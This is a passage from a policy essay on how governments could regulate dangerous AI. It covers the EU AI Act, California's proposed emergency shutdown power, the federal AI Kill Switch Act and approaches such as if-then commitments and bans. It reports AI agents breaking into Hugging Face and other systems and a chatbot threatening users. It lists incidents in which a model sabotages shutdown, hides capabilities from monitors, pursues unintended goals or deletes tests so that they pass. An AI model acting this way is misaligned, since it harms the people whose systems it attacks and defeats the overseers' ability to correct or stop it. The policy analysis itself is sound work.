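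The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made the wording of statutes more important. For 40 years, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but they must now decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress banned "dangerous AI systems" without defining them, an agency could use the researchers' test only if the courts agreed that it matched the meaning of the phrase. But the Court also said that judges must respect a statute that gives an agency discretion, for example to define a term. Legislators who expect researchers to find a boundary later could therefore pass a statute now that tells the agency to define the covered systems and lists the evidence it must consider. A court would still check whether the evidence reasonably supported the agency's definition, and a test with known error rates would help the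 agency justify that choice.

### The European route

In the European Union, legislators have already granted most of the necessary powers. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its compute threshold, or supplement it with benchmarks, through a delegated act, which is a rule the Commission itself writes. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission could therefore apply a new test to one alarming model first and amend the general threshold later.

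Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties that follow from a finding. It can demand documents and test a model. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

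The Commission's record under a related law suggests that fines will come slowly. It opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. Nobody treated that case as an emergency, so it is weak evidence of how fast the Commission would withdraw a dangerous model. Of the three governments, the EU comes closest to having the legal powers that the fifth premise requires. Its access to information is weaker, as became clear when OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident.

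### California's annual review

The first annual review of SB 53's definitions is due by January 1, 2027, but the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, which would probably have been faster.

The delay depends on the calendar. If researchers publish their finding in early February 2027, a legislator could introduce a bill that month, the governor could sign it in September, and the law would take effect on January 1, 2028, about 11 months after the finding. If the legislature instead waits for the department's next review, the bill would pass in 2028 and take effect in January 2029, 23 months after the finding.

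SB 53 also has a purpose that does not depend on quick amendments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as an answer to an evidence dilemma much like Collingridge's. Companies disclose how they manage risk, officials check what they say, and legislators use the results to write better laws. The California Legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek civil penalties, and exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law. Officials can learn from those reports, but outside researchers looking for a boundary cannot request them.

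### California's proposed shutdown power

An emergency power lets an official act first and face the usual hearings afterwards. American law contains many such powers, but their drafters wrote most of them for wars, sanctions and natural disasters. The National Emergencies Act, which a president invokes to use many of them, does not define an emergency.

On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced proposals for a power designed for AI. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organizations would test models throughout training and use. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

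A California proposal would let officials order the shutdown of an AI model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

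The developer would have the first duty to contain a failure, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that companies would have to work out procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The state's report concedes that a model already running on outside servers is hard to disable.

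CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes several proposals that would give officials better information. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research. State officials might assign auditors to companies, because an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. A METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

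None of this is law yet. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 26 that the governor was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session. He had less than six weeks left in office. Under the state constitution, a law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, unless two-thirds of each house pass it as an urgent measure. If the session ended in December, the law would normally take effect in March or around the beginning of April 2027. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on the proposals, so they could survive the change of governor.

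### The federal shutdown bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Within 90 days, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system, suspend particular users or shut everything down. The Secretary would also have to update the definitions by rule within the same 90 days and every year after. Under *Loper Bright*, courts should respect this kind of open delegation, but 90 days is far shorter than the four-year average.

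The Secretary could issue an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

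Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm." The bill is narrower in that one of four listed incidents must already have happened, but much broader in that three of the four need not hurt anyone. For example, a coding agent that deletes a test because it was told to make all the tests pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The requirement that an order be proportionate would restrain a sensible official, but the definition alone would not.

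A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, and asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers has about $1.4 million a day in AI revenue ($500 million / 365), so the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times that.

Each of the four incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not reach it. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing,"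 so a court could decide either way. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and customers were already using Sol.

Other bills would do less. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, for example, would require a shutdown mechanism but let the company decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected when Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 16. One senator can stop a bill under that procedure, so the failure shows little about how many would have voted for it. Kennedy distrusts government control of the switch, and Fable 5's American users might too. The obvious weakness of his approach is that a company may hesitate to switch off its main source of income.

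Shutting down a model that many businesses rely on could do harm. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work could stop overnight if officials used the power too readily or without clear standards. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this concern by directing the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version.

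### Objective triggers and time limits

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, wants legislators to restrict emergency powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them. Many state laws let a governor declare an emergency over almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, then suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. During the pandemic, several states limited these powers only after governors had used them. Pennsylvania voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

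For AI, Cato would require objective, verifiable findings, preferably from technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or an unexamined warning from a lab would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would specify which powers apply to AI and leave out the most sweeping ones. Cato stresses that governors could still respond in the first hours of a crisis.

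This is sound protection against abuse, but an objective trigger must be something that people can observe and agree on. Cato's example is an AI-caused disruption of the power grid. Experts could probably confirm one, but only after the power had failed. California's trigger, compelling evidence of an imminent threat, could operate earlier, but competent experts might disagree about whether the evidence is compelling. Legislators who want a trigger that is both objective and early need a measurable sign that a catastrophe is coming, and researchers have not found one.

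A time limit can partly make up for a vague trigger, because a short order needs less certainty. Suppose that shutting down a model costs the public *c* dollars a day for *d* days and would prevent a disaster costing *H*. The order is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above

*p* = *cd* / *H*

If, to use invented figures, a shutdown costs $100 million a day and could prevent a $50 billion loss, three days are worthwhile when the chance of preventing that loss is above 0.6 percent. The threshold rises to 2.8 percent for 14 days and 73 percent for a year. Officials with only a rough idea of the danger might therefore be able to justify three days but not a year.

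The 14-day limit helps only if investigators can learn something before it expires. They could probably trace an attack or close a security hole in that time. But two weeks of testing may not show whether a model has a rare harmful tendency, and the legislature would then have to vote on the same weak evidence.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of speed

Governments had many occasions to act in 2026. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, AI agents built by four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of American and Australian corporate and government systems. The Hugging Face breach has the clearest public record.

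| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| July 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce H.R. 9917 |
| September 18 | Newsom orders state agencies to prepare recommendations |
| November 16 | The agencies publish their report |
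| Same week | California's attorney general sues OpenAI over attacks by its agents |
| November 26 | H.R. 9917 is still in committee |

Four months after OpenAI's announcement, neither Congress nor California had passed a law in response. Newsom's order bound state agencies but not AI companies. The lawsuit could bind OpenAI, but only after a court rules, which may take years.

The week from July 13 to July 20 was lost because OpenAI did not know that its agents had carried out the attack, so a duty to report could not have helped. Once it knew, it told the public within a day. H.R. 9917 would have allowed 15 days, and California's proposal would allow two. Better monitoring inside the company would have saved more time than a stricter deadline. Other companies might be less willing to disclose an attack, and SB 53 often would not require them to report it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California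 agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law requires reports only for serious incidents, such as deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has begun. A break-in that injures nobody would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way.

Newsom took another 59 days after OpenAI's announcement to give his order, though he could have given the same order in July. He delayed mostly because he was unwilling to act. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a shutdown mechanism for the largest developers, and CalMatters attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. The agencies then took 59 days to write their report, which is quick for work of that scope. The remaining delay is legal, because the state cannot order a shutdown until the legislature authorizes it.

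Gaps in the science played a smaller part. Nobody needed a precise boundary to see that agents should not break into another company. But Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because he thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and he proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy replied that another study would cause more delay. Paul also asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A clear boundary would resolve that question, but a definition that covered only the largest models would do so more easily.

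Science matters more for deciding what an order should require. At a conference in October, most people the Cato Institute's writer spoke to seemed to agree that they had not seen enough evidence that laboratories could stop agents from escaping their tests. An official could order a company to stop such tests, but could not yet tell it how to run them safely.

The federal government moved much faster against Fable 5 because it had a power that it thought applied and was willing to use it.

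### Who would back an order

There is little agreement in Washington on what to require. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. If all the companies wanted to, they could adopt a new test under the accord within days, faster than by any of the legal routes. But a company under commercial pressure could stop using the test just as quickly.

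The president has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy." He can veto a bill, and he can discourage the executive agencies he directs from using powers they already have. An agency with excellent staff and a valid test might still issue no order while he is in office.

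The Congress elected in November may be friendlier to regulation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join if every Democrat voted for it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably possible, but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard at today's level of concern unless the bill were too weak to be much use.

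Wiblin suggests four ways to make progress that don't require overriding a veto. Congress can pass measures that both parties already support, such as better protection of model parameters from theft. It can attach other measures to bills the president needs, like the annual defence bill, and he would start with proper funding for CAISSI, the federal testing center. The Senate can question or reject nominees for posts that matter to AI. Both chambers can also hold hearings and make company staff answer under oath, for example about which models they are training and which safety tests they chose not to publish. Hearings would give legislators some of the information that a regulator would otherwise have to collect, but they only require companies to answer questions.

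Shutdown powers have support in both parties. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, reject a slowdown but back a kill switch, and that both hoped to pass legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3. Semafor reported in September that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune were working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats, so the bill might not cover loss of control.

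A federal law could also take power away from the states. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar them from imposing new substantive duties in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that under a November 19 summary from Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, but that no new bill text had followed. If Congress passed the original version, California might have to drop several of its new proposals.

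### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Some advocates argue that governments lack the will to act more than they lack research. They point to cheap precautions that experts have recommended for years. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for instance, can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but by mid-2026 no federal law required them to. These advocates concede that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but they think governments should at least adopt the known measures, partly because incident reports and safety cases would show where those measures fall short.

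The Hugging Face timeline mostly supports their argument, since unwillingness and missing powers caused months of delay and missing science caused much less. The argument is weaker for strict measures such as a ban. A ban has to specify where the danger starts, whereas reporting duties are basically the same wherever that is. Legislators who doubt that anyone can specify it have a respectable reason to vote against a ban, so better research might create some of the missing political will.

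A crisis could create the willingness to act much faster. Wiblin expects that it could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than today, and he wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. The USA PATRIOT Act became law within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and drew partly on powers that the Justice Department had sought for years. Congress put an expiry date on 16 of its provisions, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006, so Cato's worry about temporary powers is reasonable.

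H.R. 9917 is a small test of this strategy. The drafting stamp on Lieu's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced its role in the breach. Because the text was ready, the sponsors could introduce the bill two days after the announcement. It has not moved out of committee since, apparently because the breach was not shocking enough.

Wiblin predicts that after a worse event, legislators would no longer try to avoid burdening companies and might even want to punish them. Many legislators would be new to the subject, and the public would need a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence." A court couldn't apply such a ban until someone defined superintelligence, which is the same problem Hernandez found in outcome-based bans. The people who draft bills in advance would have to define the term or choose a measure that doesn't need a definition.

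To prepare for such an event, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published what they call a pre-mortem, a study of a disaster before it happens, in October 2026. Their hypothetical case is an AI-assisted terrorist attack that exceeds the casualty or damage figure in existing AI laws. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that they hoped to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion afterwards so that it did not happen again.

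They think the attacker would probably use either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A shutdown order could stop the commercial model but could do little about an open-weight model that people had already copied. H.R. 9917 may not cover open-weight models at all, since it refers to systems that a company offers through an interface or hosted service. Removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, according to Casper, and Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models whose safeguards users have already removed.

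Open models have stayed about six months behind the best commercial ones, and Casper expected one to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. A government that learned of a dangerous ability as soon as a commercial model had it would therefore have about six months to restrict the release of open models with the same ability. The European Commission might barely meet that deadline by designating a single model, but an ordinary American rule or a California statute would take too long.

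## Acting without a precise boundary

If the first open model with a dangerous ability appears only six months after the first commercial one, officials will probably have to act before researchers find a precise boundary. Some scholars think far-reaching rules should still wait for better evidence, while others reply that certain rules are the best way to get that evidence.

### How much evidence a rule needs

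In September 2024, days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers, including Bommasani and Arora, published a short statement titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard, because a major law aimed at a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They saw no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI.

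To get better evidence, they would study marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They would also make developers more open and monitor harm after release. Finally, they want researchers and officials to write a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific new capability, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a condition is could still agree on what to do if it arises. Ho (2025), one of the 17, made the argument in the journal *Science* in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. He wrote that the EU and the Trump administration want different things from AI, but both need evidence to get them.

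Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the right standard depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. They accept that weak science can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing information.

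Casper and colleagues doubt that the evidence will appear without rules designed to produce it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, the creation of a government institute. American states have since adopted several others.

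Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have long called for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. They point out that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the 2024 statement did not list. The authors later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong.

The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policy, and they favour transparency requirements, reports of harm and perhaps a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues want careful cost-benefit analysis before government restricts a model's use. They disagree mainly about what should come first. The 2024 statement calls for more rigorous study of which models a transparency rule should cover and how much developers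 should disclose. Casper and colleagues would start with a rough cost or compute threshold, because a company covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. Their argument is the stronger one for duties this light.

Process rules still need definitions. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later, nobody had settled which incidents counted. The EU's duty to report AI incidents has the same weakness. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. When such a definition is too narrow, officials receive less information, which is less serious than missing a dangerous model but still slows research.

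Disclosure alone also doesn't stop a dangerous release. Legislators who want to do that without a precise boundary have several substitutes to choose from.

### A broad definition and a trusted regulator

A law can cover far more models than are dangerous and let officials exempt nearly all of them. A representative of the Center for AI Policy defended its 2023 definition of frontier AI this way, explaining that the definition covered the models an agency would have authority over, and that the agency would restrict far fewer. At best, such a law places little burden on developers of harmless models and lets officials act against dangers that legislators didn't foresee.

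A critic searched Hugging Face for "Llama-2," found 3,276 models and concluded that the government would have to review each one. The Center responded by pointing to its fast-track exemption. If an official could check a fast-track form in two hours, 3,276 forms would take about 6,600 hours, or less than a year's work for four people. If each model needed two weeks of review, the agency would need almost 150 people for a year. The workload therefore depends heavily on how readily officials use the exemption.

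In a later online debate about the Center's proposals, one participant thought people disagreed about the definition because they had different intuitions about how good the regulator would be. A sceptic expected safety campaigners or large technology companies to dominate the agency, and expected it to struggle to gain public trust as a result. Another participant would accept delays to many safe models to reduce, even slightly, the chance of approving a dangerous one.

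An invented example shows how both could be reasonable. Suppose that the law covers 1,000 models, one of which would cause $10 billion of damage, and that blocking a harmless model costs the public $20 million. A regulator that has a 50 percent chance of stopping the dangerous model and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the others produces an expected benefit of

0.5 × $10 billion − 0.05 × 999 × $20 million ≈ $4 billion

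If the regulator wrongly blocks 40 percent, the result is a loss of about $3 billion, even though the legal definition and the chance of stopping the dangerous model are the same. But if the dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of damage, even this regulator is worth having. People who expect a very large catastrophe can therefore tolerate a much worse regulator than people who don't.

The main objection is that good regulators are scarce. A commenter who favoured a powerful agency thought that its leader would need real expertise and that people with that expertise would probably hate the job. Understaffing can also change a law's effect. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require the federal testing center to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center missed its deadline,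 so an overworked center would let models through untested. If the law required approval instead, an overworked agency would delay harmless models.

### Deciding the response in advance

An if-then commitment specifies a protective step that a developer must take if a model reaches a stated capability. The publication Transformer noted that the blueprint in the 2024 statement closely resembles this idea. It quoted an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments. In his example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to make sure that a determined user could not get that advice and that terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal the model.

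The best case for such commitments is political, because even someone who thinks no model will ever have the ability can accept them. Until a model has it, they require only a plan and regular tests. Governments can let companies make the commitments voluntarily, require companies to write and keep their own, or write the commitments themselves. Transformer preferred requiring companies to write their own, because nobody knew enough to fix particular triggers in law. It also warned that legislators might be too late if they started work only when a model crossed a trigger and then took 24 months.

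Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic described the safeguards for the early levels in detail but left those for later levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more.

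On February 24, 2026, it dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies finished after stronger models were available.
- Government had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
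- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described the highest standard of security for model parameters as "currently not possible."

Competition also mattered. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that one-sided promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." A law that bound every developer would largely remove that problem, at least within one country, but it would not make the tests any clearer.

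Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In a close race, that condition might never be met. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, but outsiders can't hold it to doing so because it hasn't promised to.

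An if-then commitment still needs a boundary, because someone has to recognize when the "if" has happened. Anthropic's attempt to improve its upper threshold in biology shows how hard it is to set one. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This wording is more specific than "significant help," but evaluators still couldn't ethically test directly whether a model meets it.

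### Making developers prove safety

Legislators could instead put the burden of proof on developers. A model would stay off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe enough, perhaps with a safety case. Any doubt would count against release, so nobody would need to know exactly where danger begins. The company with the most information about the model would also have to produce the evidence. Anthropic recommends something similar for the whole industry. It wants developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, and thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

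Those third parties could be private auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Casper and Bommasani are among the authors, who don't necessarily endorse every claim in the paper. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, the models only its employees use, and how its managers make safety decisions.

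The proposal has four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. For now, a company could meet its burden of proof with evidence that the auditor can't fully check.

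An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring, with conclusions that lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 could be out of date for most of the year unless auditors check between audits.

To discourage auditors from going easy on the companies that pay them, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one set up for auditors of American public companies after the Enron accounting scandal. Their recommended next steps rely on accreditation, insurance and government purchasing, and none of these steps would let an auditor stop a release. Legislators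 who want a real burden of proof would have to add that power.

Officials would also have to decide how much proof is enough, and this is the main objection to the approach. "A strong argument" is hardly more precise than "a dangerous model." If officials insist on near certainty, probably no frontier model will pass, but if they accept any plausible argument, companies that write well will pass. Anthropic itself warns that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. Published decisions could gradually clarify the standard, as court judgments do, but the first few models would face an uncertain test.

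### A ban set deliberately low

The most cautious option is to ban models well below the point where danger might start. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose this in their draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty uses these limits:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
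| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one the American states use. It would have made it illegal to train both DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues don't claim that either model was dangerous. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The limit is precise and timely, but they accept that it would prohibit a great many harmless models.

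To enforce it, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, they would reach the upper limit in

10^24 / (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

or about four years. A secret training run on that scale would therefore be very slow. The same chips would reach 10^22 in about two weeks, so the limit on chips does much less to enforce the lower threshold.

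Better algorithms would weaken both limits, as they do any fixed compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single discovery can also produce roughly two years of progress at once, as the basic design of today's language models did. The treaty would therefore restrict research too, but much less precisely. Inspectors can estimate computation from records and chips, but they would need judgment to decide whether a machine learning paper brings superintelligence closer. Lists of approved training methods would help inspectors with the runs they monitor.

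The case for the treaty depends on how likely and how severe the catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it. They admit that countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. Most of these drawbacks look small next to a 10 percent chance of extinction, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million would probably find them excessive.

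The main practical objection is that the treaty needs nearly every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for an agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

### One uncertain model under each approach

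Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Testers have found no dangerous ability, but the developer can't rule out that a skilled team could use the model to design a new pathogen. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about automated AI research in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for that ability, but found it increasingly hard to be confident and had to rely on more subjective judgments than it wanted (Anthropic, 2026).

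The table assumes that each approach has the force of law and that officials apply it as intended.

| Approach | What happens to the model | Who pays if it is harmless | Who pays if it is dangerous | Research still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition with discretion | Officials decide whether to approve, restrict or hold it | The developer and its customers, if officials restrict it | The public, if officials approve it | Enough for officials to make good decisions |
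| If-then commitment | The developer may release it, because no test has met the trigger | Almost nobody | The public | A reliable trigger and safeguards that work |
| Burden of proof | It stays off the market until the developer makes a good enough case | The developer and its customers, through delay | The public, if the auditor accepts a bad argument | An agreed standard of proof and better auditing methods |
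| Cautious ban | The developer never trains it | Everyone who would have benefited | Nobody, unless someone breaks the ban | Little at the start, but a great deal before the ban can end |

Under an if-then commitment, what happens after an inconclusive test depends on how the trigger is worded. If the trigger is a positive test result, the developer can release the model without extra safeguards. If the trigger is the developer's failure to rule the ability out, the developer must add them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The second wording makes the commitment much more like a burden of proof, so the wording can matter more here than the choice between the two approaches.

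The developer in this example has already trained the model, but a broad definition or a burden of proof could still keep the model from customers. The treaty, however, is designed to stop training. Scher and colleagues note that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive measures. Governments would therefore have to adopt the ban before anyone trained such a model, when the evidence for the ban is weakest.

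An unjustified ban could also last a long time. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift a ban once alignment researchers had solved problems consistently for years and experts agreed on how to align a superintelligence, among other conditions. These conditions require much more than a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Researchers would also have to meet them without training any model above the limit, so they might learn more slowly about the systems they were trying to make safe.
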